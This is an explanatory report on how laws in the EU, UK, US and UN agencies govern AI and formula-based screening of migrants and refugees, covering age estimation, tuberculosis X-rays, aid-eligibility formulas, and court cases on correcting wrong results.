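The Act divides duties between a system's supplier and the authority that uses it. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the supplier must identify and reduce risks, and consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. The supplier must also train and test the system on data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom authorities will use it.

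The supplier must also tell the authority how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The design must let staff override the output and help them stay aware of automation bias.

The authority must assign oversight of the system to competent, trained people with the power to act. It must normally keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist a decision about them. Before first using a system, a public authority must also assess its effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must cover who is likely to be affected, how staff will oversee the system, and what the authority will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

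These duties would address several of the problems described earlier. For example, a supplier of age estimation software could not quote only an average error if its product worked much worse on girls from Sub-Saharan Africa. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no maximum error rate, so it does not specify how many 17-year-olds a tool may class as adults.

A tool that meets the Act's duties can still be unlawful under asylum or privacy law. *Recital 60*, which helps courts interpret the Act, says governments should not use AI to get around the Refugee Convention or to return people to danger.

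The EU AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025 but cover few of the tools described here. The European Commission thinks that scoring migrants' general trustworthiness over time and across different settings could amount to banned "social scoring". But a tool that uses nationality to rank visa applicants by their predicted risk of overstaying would normally be high-risk but legal.

### When the duties begin

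The duties for the uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The official text on EUR-Lex and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* give these dates:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for new high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |
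| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for AI components of large EU databases that were in service before 2 August 2027 |

The large databases include ETIAS and the Schengen Information System, which border guards use to look up alerts. If ETIAS started using an AI component in early 2027, that component could run for more than three years before it had to comply.

Other older systems must comply sooner if their design changes significantly. But *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the grace period applies to a whole product model, so a supplier that has lawfully sold one copy before the duties begin can keep selling identical copies under the old rules. A border agency could therefore buy such a product in 2028 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

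### Was the delay justified?

EU lawmakers said the delay was needed because the technical standards that suppliers use to show compliance were not ready on time, and neither were the national authorities meant to supervise the suppliers. They argued that starting anyway would have raised costs and led countries to apply the rules differently. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems are high-risk, and published only a draft in May.

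This is a reasonable argument for postponing some of the technical duties, since a supplier cannot easily show that its data are representative if no one has settled how to measure that. The argument for postponing every duty is weaker, because an authority doesn't need a technical standard to tell Yonas that software helped to decide his case, or to keep a record of the result. Lawmakers could have introduced those two duties earlier for tools that were clearly on the list.

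The delay also means that the EU's new border screening procedure, which began in June 2026, will run for almost 18 months before the AI Act's main duties start. Governments can test their tools properly in that time, but those duties do not yet require them to.

### A private register and a missing second check

Suppliers and public authorities must register high-risk systems in an EU database. Article 49 puts entries for migration, asylum and border control systems in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Unlike public entries, these leave out the description of the system's data and logic and the summary of the authority's fundamental rights assessment.

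Some secrecy is reasonable, because a people smuggler who learned which travel patterns trigger a security check could tell clients to avoid those patterns. But this argument hardly applies to tools that measure bodies. Knowing that Finland uses BoneXpert doesn't help an adult make their wrist bones look like a child's. A public entry could give the tool's name, purpose and error rates without revealing any security rules.

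Verfassungsblog's *Regulating AI at Europe's Borders* (2024) argues that exceptions like these make it harder to hold authorities accountable. Statewatch's *Cop out security exemptions in the artificial intelligence act* argues more broadly that border surveillance already pushes refugees onto dangerous routes and that AI would increase the danger. That is mainly an argument against more surveillance, but secrecy also makes it harder to correct an age or health tool whose use is otherwise justified.

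The Act's exception to its two-person check matters less for the tools described here. When software identifies someone remotely by comparing their face or other biometric data with a database, two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Governments may drop this check in migration and border control if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The check does not cover facial age estimation, because that software does not identify anyone. Britain's two-officer rule is separate.

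### Limits on automated decisions in EU law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, such as a visa refusal. The rule covers automated processing in general, so it can apply to a simple formula as well as to AI.

Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Automated decisions that use health data face stricter conditions. Governments can rely on the second exception, so Article 22 does not completely prevent them from automating immigration decisions.

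The main weakness of Article 22 is the word "solely". The article does not normally apply if an official really considers a score along with other evidence. But an official's signature alone may not be enough to avoid it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. A border authority that almost always followed its software could face the same argument. The applicant would need evidence of how often staff overruled the software, and authorities rarely publish this.

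### What the UK changed in 2025

The UK kept the GDPR's rule after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with a more permissive one. Organisations may now make many significant decisions automatically if they tell people about each decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on especially sensitive data, including health data.

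A facial age estimate has less legal protection than an X-ray. According to POST, it generally does not count as especially sensitive biometric data because it does not identify anyone. A fully automated decision based on Yonas's chest X-ray would therefore face stricter limits than one based on his estimated age, although either decision could change his life.

The Home Office says officers will decide, so the rules on automated decisions may never apply to its age estimates. The test under the 2025 Act is whether a person had "meaningful" involvement in the decision. An officer who questioned the migrant and sometimes overruled the software would probably meet that test, but one who routinely clicked "accept" might not. The government can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

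Other laws apply even if the officer is meaningfully involved. POST lists the general data protection duties of fairness and transparency, the right to privacy, and possibly the Equality Act if the software works less well for some groups. No single British law governs facial age estimation.

### What US agencies must do

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, sets general rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Decisions to detain people or refuse them entry clearly have such effects.

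The memorandum requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, offer a way to appeal. It gave agencies a year to comply and required them to stop using noncompliant tools, but an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver. It does not cover national security systems.

As in the EU, a tool that uses a fixed formula can fall outside the rules. The memorandum does not count a system as AI if its behaviour depends only on rules that people wrote, which would probably exclude a tool that recommended detention by adding up points set by officials. It would cover a trained model that predicts who will abscond, provided the model's score was a principal basis for detention, but an agency might argue that the score was only one factor among many.

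These rules are internal government instructions that the White House can replace without a vote in Congress. The main federal privacy statute, the Privacy Act of 1974, offers little help because it generally protects only citizens and permanent residents. The CDC's instructions for tuberculosis screening abroad are more specific than any of these rules, since they require a radiologist to interpret every X-ray.

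### What UN agencies require of themselves

UN agencies follow their own policies. UN-wide privacy principles from 2018 call for fair processing, clear purposes, accurate data and openness with the people concerned. UNHCR's 2015 data protection policy lets refugees object to the use of their data and ask to see, correct or delete it. IOM and WFP have adopted similar principles.

The UN also adopted ethical principles for AI in 2022. As a rule, its organisations must not let AI make decisions that affect people's fundamental rights, and staff must be able to override a system. People should know when AI informs a decision that may affect their rights. The AI principles do not clearly cover a fixed formula for food aid, but the privacy principles apply to the personal data it uses.

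The policies are sensible but leave much to the agencies' discretion. They do not set a maximum exclusion error or clearly require an agency to publish a formula's weights. In Kenya's camps, the agencies have not published the full criteria for the four ration categories, despite their commitment to openness.

National law may apply to the government's part in such a system. In Kenya, the government holds refugees' details in its social protection registry, and the Data Protection Act of 2019 limits decisions based solely on automated processing, much as the GDPR does. But if WFP or UNHCR makes the decision, the agency's legal immunity normally keeps the case out of Kenya's courts.

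## Can the person screened get a wrong result corrected?

Some people get a wrong result corrected. In late 2025, for example, British border officers treated hundreds of people as adults before fuller assessments found them to be children. But people usually need outside help to contest a result, and many succeed only after it has harmed them.

A wrong result can go uncorrected for three reasons. The law may give no right to a review. A person who has that right may be unable to use it, for example because they are in a detention centre without a lawyer or an interpreter. Or the correction may come too late, as when a court rules that a boy was a child when he was screened, but he is 20 by the time of the ruling. A new right of appeal addresses only the first problem, because people also need legal help and timely decisions.

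### The six parts of recourse, tool by tool

The table gives rough ratings for the main tools. "Partly" means that people get some of what they need, or that only some people get it. The ETIAS ratings are based on its written rules because the system is not running yet.

| Tool | Knowing the result | Reasons | Evidence | Enough time | Independent reviewer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis X-rays for US visas | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Yes, after a wait |
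| ETIAS epidemic rules | Yes | Partly | Partly | Often not | Yes | Partly |
| Bone and tooth tests in Europe | Usually | Partly | Partly | Often not | In some countries | Partly |
| UK initial age decision | Yes | Partly | Unclear for face estimates | Often not | Yes | Partly |
| Cash formula in Lebanon | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | For a few |
| Ration categories in Kenya | Yes | No | No | Partly | Unclear | For some |

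A sputum test will normally clear a healthy visa applicant who has a suspicious X-ray, so the applicant doesn't have to contest the result. But if a US consular officer refuses a visa, US courts generally will not review the refusal, a rule the Supreme Court reaffirmed in 2024.

Overall, correction procedures are weakest in the reasons and evidence they give people. Refugees in Kenya's camps know their ration category but not the full criteria. Syrian families in Lebanon learned by text message whether they would receive cash, but they could not look up the formula's weights, which the researchers had not published. Both groups can say that a result is wrong but cannot show where the mistake is.

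Whether a wrong result can be corrected also depends on the reviewer's powers. A British social worker can set aside the border officers' view and make a new assessment, but the staff who handled complaints to UNHCR in Lebanon in the 2018 round had to accept the formula's rating.

### Britain: no appeal, only judicial review

A young person in Britain cannot appeal the initial age decision, and Jha notes that officers usually make it before the young person has spoken to a lawyer. The young person can challenge it in court only through judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. This requires the court's permission, and the young person must normally apply within three months.

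It is easier to seek a correction outside the courts. Under the staff guidance quoted in the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of BF (Eritrea)) v Secretary of State* (2021), the letter rejecting a person's claimed age states that they can ask a local authority for an assessment. Officers must review their decision if they later receive relevant new evidence. In June 2026, after comments from councils and charities, the Home Office revised its procedure for referring people whose age is in question. The Home Office's *Interim operational instruction 07/2026* (2026) covers people who dispute their age while in a removal centre.

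According to EIN, 6,420 people underwent age assessments in the year to March 2026, or 7% of asylum claimants. Before 2020, the annual share was 1% to 3%.

If the council also decides that the person is an adult, they can seek judicial review of its assessment. Since a 2009 Supreme Court ruling, judges in these cases have decided the person's age themselves, rather than only checking whether the social workers acted reasonably. This makes the review much more useful, but also slower. In one recent case before the Upper Tribunal, a judge refused permission without a hearing. A second judge granted it in an order sealed on 31 December 2025 and sent the case to the tribunal to determine the claimant's age. The tribunal listed a preliminary hearing for 20 May 2026, nearly five months later.

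Another claimant, an Iranian known as ZHB, arrived by small boat in October 2022 and said he was 16. Solicitors Journal's *ZHB v Cardiff City Council* reports that the council assessed him as an adult a year later and that the High Court dismissed his challenge in 2026. The court may well have been right, but if he was 16 when he arrived, he would have turned 18 by October 2024, so winning in 2026 could not have put him in children's care.

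### The Supreme Court's reasoning in BF

BF, an Eritrean, went to the police in Tunbridge Wells in March 2014 and said he was 16 and had arrived that day in the back of a lorry. Two immigration officers judged him to be significantly over 18, and one thought he was in his mid-20s. Italy, where he had claimed asylum in 2013, had recorded the same birthday but a birth year ten years earlier.

The Home Office detained him for about nine months, in two periods, while it tried to return him to Italy. Social workers from Newport council then assessed him twice and found him to be an adult both times. He challenged the assessments, and the council settled by commissioning an independent one, which accepted the age he had given. The Home Office disputed that result when he sued for wrongful detention.

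In a separate case, BF challenged the policy itself, arguing that judging age by appearance is so unreliable that the policy was bound to put some children in detention unlawfully. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2019. It put the margin of error at about five years, which meant officers should treat a person as an adult only if they looked at least 23. The Home Office raised the threshold to 25 while it appealed, and in July 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the original policy had been lawful.

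The UK Supreme Court reasoned that a policy is unlawful if it directs officials to act against their legal duty. This one told officers to treat children as children and adults as adults, as the law required. Officers might misjudge someone's age in practice, but that possibility did not put the policy in conflict with the law. Ministers have no general duty to issue guidance that removes the risk of mistakes. When an official breaks the law, the court said, "the remedy is to have access to the courts".

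The court also said that a threshold of 23 or 25 would lead officers to wrongly treat many adults as children, which would defeat Parliament's decision to draw the line at 18. The judges left open whether the Home Office's duty to protect children's welfare could justify such a threshold. That question could arise again if the department sets a high challenge age for facial age estimation.

The judges found that nothing in the policy stopped anyone from going to court. That is a reasonable answer to the legal question, but it makes individual court cases the main protection against error, and the judges did not examine how many wrongly assessed children manage to bring one. BF had skilled lawyers, and he still needed three assessments and a lawsuit against a council before anyone in Britain officially accepted his age.

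### What the European court required

The European Court of Human Rights has set minimum standards for age assessments without ruling on how accurate the tests are. Its leading case concerns Ousainou Darboe, a Gambian who reached Sicily in June 2016. Italy placed him in a centre for children, then moved him to an adult centre in Cona, near Venice, which held about 1,400 people in space meant for 542. His health card gave a date of birth that made him 17.

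In October a doctor X-rayed Darboe's wrist, compared the image with the Greulich and Pyle atlas and put his bone age at 18. The doctor's report included no margin of error, and nobody gave Darboe a copy. The authorities never issued a formal decision on his age, so he had nothing to appeal.

He found lawyers at the centre. In January 2017 they asked a Venice court to appoint a guardian, and the judge wrote on the first page that the police should make the necessary checks. The lawyers heard nothing more. They also had a second doctor apply a newer method to the same X-ray, who found the result compatible with the birth date on the health card.

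In *Darboe and Camara v. Italy* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights found that Italy had violated Darboe's right to private life, subjected him to inhuman and degrading treatment and given him no effective remedy. The court held that the state must presume that a person who claims to be a child is one, and must support this presumption with procedural safeguards, including a guardian or representative, access to a lawyer, and enough information to take part in the assessment. The court developed this reasoning in *A.C. v. France* in January 2025, according to the legal blog Strasbourg Observers (2025).

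In *F.B. c. Belgique* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for F.B., a Guinean who had arrived in Belgium in August 2019 and said she was 16. Belgian doctors X-rayed her wrist and collarbone, scanned her teeth and estimated her age at 21.7, give or take two years. A specially trained official interviewed her only after the tests. The court held that a state needs a person's free and informed consent to such tests and should use them only as a last resort. The Belgian leaflet had invited her to express an opinion but had not mentioned that the tests required her consent.

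In November 2019, F.B. asked the Council of State, Belgium's highest administrative court, to annul the decision. The court dismissed her case in May 2021, ruling that she no longer had a legal interest in the outcome because, by her own account, she had turned 18 that January. It relied on the same date of birth that the authorities had refused to believe. She could have won only if the court had ruled in the 14 months between her filing and her birthday.

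The European court did not decide whether this rule was fair, because her lawyer raised the point after the deadline. In *A mixed assessment on age assessment*, Desmet, Derluyn and Lembrechts (2025) regret the lack of a ruling and criticise the judges for declining to assess the reliability of bone tests. Their research centres at Ghent University had intervened in the case, so they are not neutral. But their criticism is fair, because a country could get proper consent, conduct a careful interview and still rely on a test that often mistakes 17-year-olds for adults.

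The judges also did not find that either applicant had been a child. F.B. had registered in Germany with a date of birth that made her 18, and Belgian officials noticed that the Guinean authorities had supposedly certified one of her documents on a Saturday, when their offices were closed. The rulings protect the right to a fair procedure, and adults have sometimes benefited from it too.

### What the UN committee required

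Spanish police intercepted a boat carrying N.B.F., a young man from Côte d'Ivoire, on 26 January 2017, and he told them he was 16. The next day, a hospital X-rayed his hand and reported a bone age of "over 19", and a prosecutor declared him an adult. A day later, a judge sent him to a detention centre to await deportation. He could not appeal against the prosecutor's ruling in court.

Spain replied that prosecutors could reopen the question if he produced new evidence and that he could ask a civil court to determine his age. It also complained that he had offered no proof that he was a child, and said that a man who made the same claim in an earlier case had turned out to be 20. These are fair points, but a teenager who has lost his papers and spent his second night in the country in detention would struggle to find evidence of his age.

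The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child found against Spain in its *Views adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol to the Convention* (2019). The International Commission of Jurists' *N.B.F. v Spain* records that the committee called for a fair assessment procedure with a chance to appeal, and said the person should get the benefit of the doubt until the process is over. In February 2017, the committee had asked Spain to move N.B.F. to a children's centre while it considered his case. Spain instead released him as an adult into the care of a private foundation. The committee found that this too was a violation but, unlike a court, it cannot enforce its findings.

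### Why people don't use the rights they have

Detention makes every step of a challenge harder, and removal can end the challenge before anyone has considered it. Since August 2025, Britain has detained some people who arrive by small boat in order to return them to France under a "one in, one out" agreement. The scheme excludes children, but in its *Age disputed children briefing May 2026* (2026), JRS UK, a charity that works with people in detention, counted at least 141 people in the scheme whose age was in dispute. At least 64 of them have since been found to be children by a council or are being looked after by one while it investigates. Britain had already removed 18 of the 141 to France. It is unclear how many of those 18 were children, and a British council can hardly assess them once they are in France.

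JRS UK also reports that people in detention find it extremely difficult to get legal advice. There appear to be no public figures on how many people in British age disputes have a lawyer. The best-known American study, by Ingrid Eagly and Steven Shafer, covered more than 1.2 million deportation cases decided between 2007 and 2012. Only 14% of detained people had a lawyer. Among those who got a custody hearing, 44% of people with a lawyer won release, compared with 11% of those without. Lawyers may choose stronger cases, so representation probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

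Language barriers and missing information can prevent people from challenging a result. Darboe said officials questioned him without an interpreter and told him nothing about his rights. N.B.F. said there was no record that anyone had translated a consent form for him. Even people with lawyers can miss deadlines, as F.B.'s late complaint shows.

Some people drop out of contact before their case is decided. Darboe's fellow applicant, Moussa Camara, had also ended up in the adult centre at Cona. By June 2021 his lawyers had lost touch with him, and the European Court of Human Rights dropped his part of the case without considering it. A young man who has to move between countries to find work or safety may be unable to wait five years for the court's decision.

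Fear of complaining is hard to measure. A refugee may depend on one agency for food, identity papers and a chance of resettlement, and may worry that a complaint will count against them even if the agency would never retaliate. Anonymous complaints can expose a general problem, but they can't correct one family's ration because staff need to know which family it is.

These rights don't help a person who never learns of the error, such as a traveller whose tuberculosis the screening missed. If border officers don't tell a boy at Dover that software estimated his age as 22, he can't ask anyone to check the photograph.

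### Why refugees can't sue the UN agencies

UNHCR and WFP are part of the United Nations, and a 1946 treaty gives the UN immunity from legal proceedings in national courts unless it waives that immunity. Even with a good lawyer, a family in Kakuma who lost their rations through a mistake therefore has no court that can order WFP to restore them.

Immunity stops a government that wants refugees to leave from using its own courts to seize an agency's food or control how it distributes aid. To balance this, the treaty requires the UN to provide other ways of settling private legal claims against it. But the UN itself decides which claims this covers. After peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, the UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation, and in 2016 a US appeals court upheld its immunity. A legal claim over who qualifies for food aid would probably fail too.

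Internal complaints are the main alternative to going to court. Staff can correct a wrong household size, add a missing disability or move a family to a higher category much faster than a court can. However, the reviewers usually work for the agencies that made the decision, and a family has little recourse if the reviewers refuse to change it.

The agencies could close much of this gap without giving up their immunity by publishing their criteria, letting a panel from outside the programme overrule a family's category, and replacing any rations the family missed. Governments can still be sued for their part in such decisions, though a refugee may find it hard to prove which partner made the mistake.

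### The Indonesian boys in Australian prisons

The largest known correction of X-ray age tests took place in Australia. Between 2008 and 2011, Australian authorities arrested many young Indonesians who had crewed boats carrying asylum seekers. Adults convicted of people smuggling faced a mandatory minimum sentence of five years, while children were usually sent home. Police and prosecutors used wrist X-rays and the Greulich and Pyle atlas to argue that boys who said they were under 18 were adults.

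Ali Yasmin was 13 when Australia intercepted his boat in December 2009. A court convicted him as an adult a year later, and he served his sentence in a maximum-security prison for men. Before the trial, Australian officials had received Indonesian documents that supported his age, but the court did not see them.

Pressure from lawyers, journalists and Indonesian diplomats led the government to review the cases of convicted crew members. In 2012 it released 15 of them early because they might have been children, and Yasmin went home that May. An Australian Human Rights Commission inquiry concluded that wrist X-rays could not show whether a person was over 18.

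Clearing their names took much longer. An appeal court in Western Australia quashed Yasmin's conviction in 2017 and those of six others in 2022. Yasmin also led a class action on behalf of more than 100 Indonesians, which the Australian government agreed to settle in 2023 for A$27.5 million. These cases are strong evidence that even poor foreigners who have already left the country can contest a wrong result, but the money came more than a decade after the boys had left prison.

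### When the correction came

| Person | Disputed decision | First relief | Last ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboe, Italy | October 2016 | Move to a children's centre, February 2017 | July 2022 | €7,500 and part of his costs |
| N.B.F., Spain | January 2017 | Release as an adult, February 2017 | September 2018 | A finding against Spain |
| F.B., Belgium | September 2019 | None before she turned 18 | March 2025 | €5,000 |
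| BF, Britain | March 2014 | Final release from detention, March 2015 | July 2021 | Lost the policy case; an independent assessment accepted his age |
| Yasmin, Australia | December 2010 | Release from prison, May 2012 | 2017 | Conviction quashed, then a share of the settlement |

In all five cases, the last ruling came after the person had turned 18 by their own account. Unlike most legal disputes, such as a claim for unpaid wages, a dispute over age can't be put right years later, because a 23-year-old can't go back to live with a foster family and money can acknowledge the harm but repair little of it.

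Temporary protection can come much faster. Darboe's lawyers asked the European court for an urgent order on 21 January 2017. The court issued one on 14 February, and Italy moved him to a children's centre on 18 February. He turned 18 on 22 February according to his health card, although he later gave a birth date three months after the one on the card.

Under the EU's new asylum rules, in force since June 2026, authorities must treat applicants as children throughout the age assessment and appoint a representative as soon as possible, according to *Age assessment and representation of unaccompanied minors*. Desmet and colleagues add that officials may use medical tests only if doubts remain after a broader assessment, which must include a psychosocial evaluation.

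Some adults will live among children while they wait, but children no longer lose their place in children's care because an assessment is slow. The rules cover only people who apply for asylum in the EU, so they would not protect a boy in Belgium who had not applied, or one Britain was about to fly to France.

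## Who chooses the tools, and who bears their errors?

Governments and aid agencies choose the screening tools, set the thresholds and usually hold the test results. The people screened suffer the consequences of many of the errors and have almost no say in which kind of error is more likely. Britain's plan for facial age estimation is the best-documented example, because a leak and a scientific committee's published minutes show how the Home Office prepared it.

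### Who decides and who pays

| Tool | Who sets the threshold or rule | Are its error rates public? | Who pays for one error | Who pays for the opposite error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial age estimation in the UK (in testing) | Home Office | Partly, through US tests and a leak | Child treated as an adult: the child | Adult treated as a child: the council that houses them, and perhaps children placed with them |
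| Tuberculosis X-ray software | The screening programme | Yes, for several products | Healthy person flagged: the applicant, who waits for sputum results | Sick person cleared: that person and anyone they infect |
| ETIAS epidemic rules (not yet running) | European Commission and Frontex | No | Healthy traveller refused: the traveller | Infected traveller admitted: anyone they infect |
| Cash formula in Lebanon | UNHCR and WFP, within their budget | Yes | Poor family left out: that family | Better-off family included: a poorer family the money no longer reaches |
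| Ration categories in Kenya | WFP, UNHCR and the government | No | Family placed too low: that family | Family placed too high: others who share the same budget |

The bodies that set the thresholds bear little of the harm from either kind of error. The Home Office may have to pay damages if it unlawfully detains a child, but GMIAU points out that in other cases councils and charities deal with much of the harm.

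Politics can also make one error seem more urgent than the other. In a press release quoted by Lighthouse Reports, the Home Office promised that AI would "root out illegal migrants gaming the system by posing as children". The department's later guide puts more weight on its legal duty to protect children. A low challenge age would harm some 17-year-olds, who cannot vote, but a minister who mainly fears headlines about adults in schools has a reason to prefer one.

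### What the Home Office has disclosed

Lighthouse Reports asked the Home Office for its test report under freedom of information law. The Home Office refused, arguing that it needed a "safe space" to debate the issue "away from external interference and distraction". That is a fair reason to protect unfinished advice to ministers but a poor one to withhold measurements, especially once ministers have chosen the technology, because publishing an error rate does not change it.

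The government told Parliament little more. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether it would publish its evaluation, and Hanson promised only "further updates" in due course. In April 2026 Hanson disclosed that the tests had used about 2.5 million images and described the method as effective, but gave no error rates. In its guide published the next month, the Home Office acknowledged that the technology's estimates are less precise around the age of 18 and that accuracy can vary between ethnic groups, but it cited figures from US tests, and its own results became public only through the leak.

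The Home Office has also not published its impact assessments. A data protection impact assessment describes a project's privacy risks and how an organisation will reduce them, while an equality assessment considers whether some groups will fare worse. In June 2026, 63 organisations asked for both in an open letter that appears in Human Rights Watch's *UK* (2026). They also asked how a young person could examine and contest an estimate. The Home Office had still not published the assessments by late October, according to Foxglove, which helped write the letter.

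Norris, the border security minister, told Parliament in 2025 that the department considers equality throughout the development of its asylum policy. That may well be true. But unless the department publishes its assessments, which UK data protection law does not generally require, nobody outside it can check whether officials noticed the high error rates for African girls, or what they plan to do about them.

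The Home Office has become more open about human decisions. In 2025, *Lord Hanson to Bns Brinton* acknowledged that the department was not publishing up-to-date data on age assessments and said it expected to resume in early 2026. It resumed that year, allowing estimates of how often officers mistake children for adults. Other uses of AI remain unclear. In November, *AI is creating a 'digital hostile environment', report warns* (Elton, 2026) described a report that found the public does not know how the Home Office is using the technology.

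### Why did the scientific committee close?

From late 2022 the Age Estimation Science Advisory Committee (AESAC) gave the Home Office independent advice on estimating age. Its members included a medical statistician, a forensic geneticist, paediatricians and a social worker.

In October 2024, according to minutes from AESAC (2025), a co-chair reported that the new minister had concerns about X-rays and MRI and preferred facial age estimation. The committee asked what its role would be, and officials agreed to clarify this and to provide error rates after the tests. Some members later discussed the test report with the department's biometrics ethics group and one of its biometrics staff. Nobody from the policy team attended, although several of the members' questions were for them.

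On 17 July 2025 officials told the committee in confidence that it would close. They said that ministers had set it up to examine X-rays and MRI, which were no longer the priority, and that a spending review made its cost hard to justify. Five days later the government announced it would pursue facial age estimation. In the same statement, published by UK Parliament, the minister promised to "continue to consult closely with experts in the field".

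Two former members have criticised the decision. Tim Cole, the statistician, told The Independent he suspected the Home Office had closed the committee because "we would have been quite damning". Denise Syndercombe-Court, the geneticist, thought officials wanted to move quickly and said they had not asked for the committee's view. The Home Office replied that facial age estimation needed different kinds of expertise.

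The minutes of the July meeting, which both of them attended, only partly support the claim that nobody consulted the committee. AESAC members raised concerns with officials about the software and the statistics in the test report. They offered to write a statistical review, which the minutes record as "subject to a formal request", and Cole says the department turned his offer down. Members also agreed that the software had advantages. The co-chairs found the officials' arguments about cost and sparing children further trauma "compelling", but questioned how useful the software would be on the evidence so far. The committee could therefore object in meetings, but the department does not appear to have asked for its formal advice on the results.

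The official reasons are only partly convincing. According to AESAC's public web page, *Age Estimation Science Advisory Committee*, its remit covered "existing and emerging scientific approaches", and members reminded officials that this had originally included facial ageing. The Home Office has a stronger argument about expertise, since the page lists no specialist in machine learning or face analysis. But AESAC's minutes show that in April 2024 the department was already considering bringing in the biometrics ethics group for its knowledge of AI. A medical statistician was also well qualified to judge how often a test mistakes children for adults. Saving money may have been a real motive, and nothing in the minutes proves Cole's suspicion. Whatever the motive, the department lost its standing panel of age specialists just as it chose a new method.

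Some independent advice remains. The ethics group continues as the Science and Technology Ethics Advisory Committee, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025), which republishes parliamentary records. The Home Office has also commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review its test and trial reports. The laboratory earlier tested facial recognition for the department, and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights cited the results when it raised concerns about racial bias with ministers. That precedent is encouraging, but a review of reports is narrower than a new test, and the Home Office does not appear to have said whether it will publish the findings. The findings will be most useful if they are published before the software is used at the border and include error rates by age, sex and region.

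### Can people refuse?

Consent is free only if a person can refuse without losing something they need. Suppose officers at Dover ask Yonas for a photograph so that software can estimate his age. His consent would mean very little if he believed that refusing would make him look like a liar. It would be meaningful if he could say no and have two officers judge his age as they do now, without holding the refusal against him.

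The Home Office has not explained what will happen to someone who refuses. When asked whether people would get information without requesting it, Hanson said only that "full information and guidance will be available" to those who undergo the procedure, but information alone does not give them a choice.

Officers already ask some young people to sign a "Statement of Age" form. The chief inspector recommended guidance to ensure that these young people understand the form, the consequences of signing or not signing it, and how officials might use it later. The Home Office accepted the recommendation. The need for such guidance suggests that a signature can prove little when someone has just arrived and may not have spoken to a lawyer.

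Refusal can have even worse consequences in a refugee camp. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that UNHCR had collected data from Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh as they registered for aid cards, and that the Bangladeshi government had passed the data to Myanmar, the country they had fled. Nearly all of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed said nobody had mentioned Myanmar when they registered. UNHCR replied that staff had asked separately for permission to share the data and that refugees could refuse without losing aid. Even if staff did ask, a hungry family might not have believed that refusing was safe.

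Under the recitals of the GDPR, the European privacy law, consent is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly if a public authority is asking. An authority that controls entry or food should therefore justify a tool by showing that it is lawful, necessary and accurate enough, not by relying on a signed consent form. People should still be able to refuse a medical procedure such as an X-ray.

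### Should aid agencies keep their criteria secret?

Janmyr and Mourad (2018), in *Categorising Syrians in Lebanon as ‘vulnerable’*, describe M, a Syrian in his mid-thirties who lived in Lebanon with his wife, his mother and two children. Neighbours had told him that a family with one earner and five dependants qualified for food aid. His brother's family still got aid, but M had received none for more than a year. He thought this might be because his brother's wife was ill, or because his own household had three adults.

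The researchers, who studied Syrian refugees in Lebanon between 2013 and 2017, found that agencies deliberately kept the exact criteria obscure. Agencies did this partly to stop people from making false claims to fit the criteria, and partly because the cut-offs changed with each new round of funding.

False claims matter when money is short, because a family that lies to get onto the list can displace a poorer one. But the risk depends on whether the agency can check the claim. It is hard to verify whether a relative sends money from abroad, and much easier to verify how many children a family has registered. An agency could publish the criteria it can check and withhold the weights of a few that it can't. It could also tell each family which facts it holds about them and which counted most against them. M could then correct a mistake about his household, or at least know what had counted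 against him.

Changing cut-offs are an even weaker reason for secrecy. The agency could publish each cut-off with a date and say that it reflects the budget. A family would then also know whether it had lost aid because officials thought it was better off or because the money had run out.

Openness would let outsiders challenge the criteria as well as individual results. Janmyr and Mourad argue that agencies tend to overlook the vulnerability of young and single men. Having a job usually makes a person seem less vulnerable, but in an International Rescue Committee survey they cite, one in five Syrian men reported exploitation and abuse at work. A refugee cannot dispute that assumption without knowing the agency makes it. Janmyr and Mourad accept that some criteria "may be inevitable" when funding is limited, so their argument does not require equal aid for everyone.

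### Are migrants test subjects?

Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, argued in *Technological Testing Grounds* (2020) that states test intrusive technology at borders because regulation there is weak and officials have wide discretion. Mirca Madianou, a media scholar, calls a related pattern in humanitarian work "technocolonialism". In her account, agencies and companies gain data and experience from refugees, who bear the risks when a system fails. Tendayi Achiume, then the UN special rapporteur on racism, told the UN General Assembly in 2020 that governments and other bodies were using digital technology at borders in unusually experimental, dangerous and discriminatory ways.

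Their shared argument is about power as much as accuracy. A company that tries a faulty product on wealthy customers risks lawsuits and lost sales. If it tries the same product on people who cannot refuse, vote or easily sue, the failures cost it less, so it has less reason to fix them.

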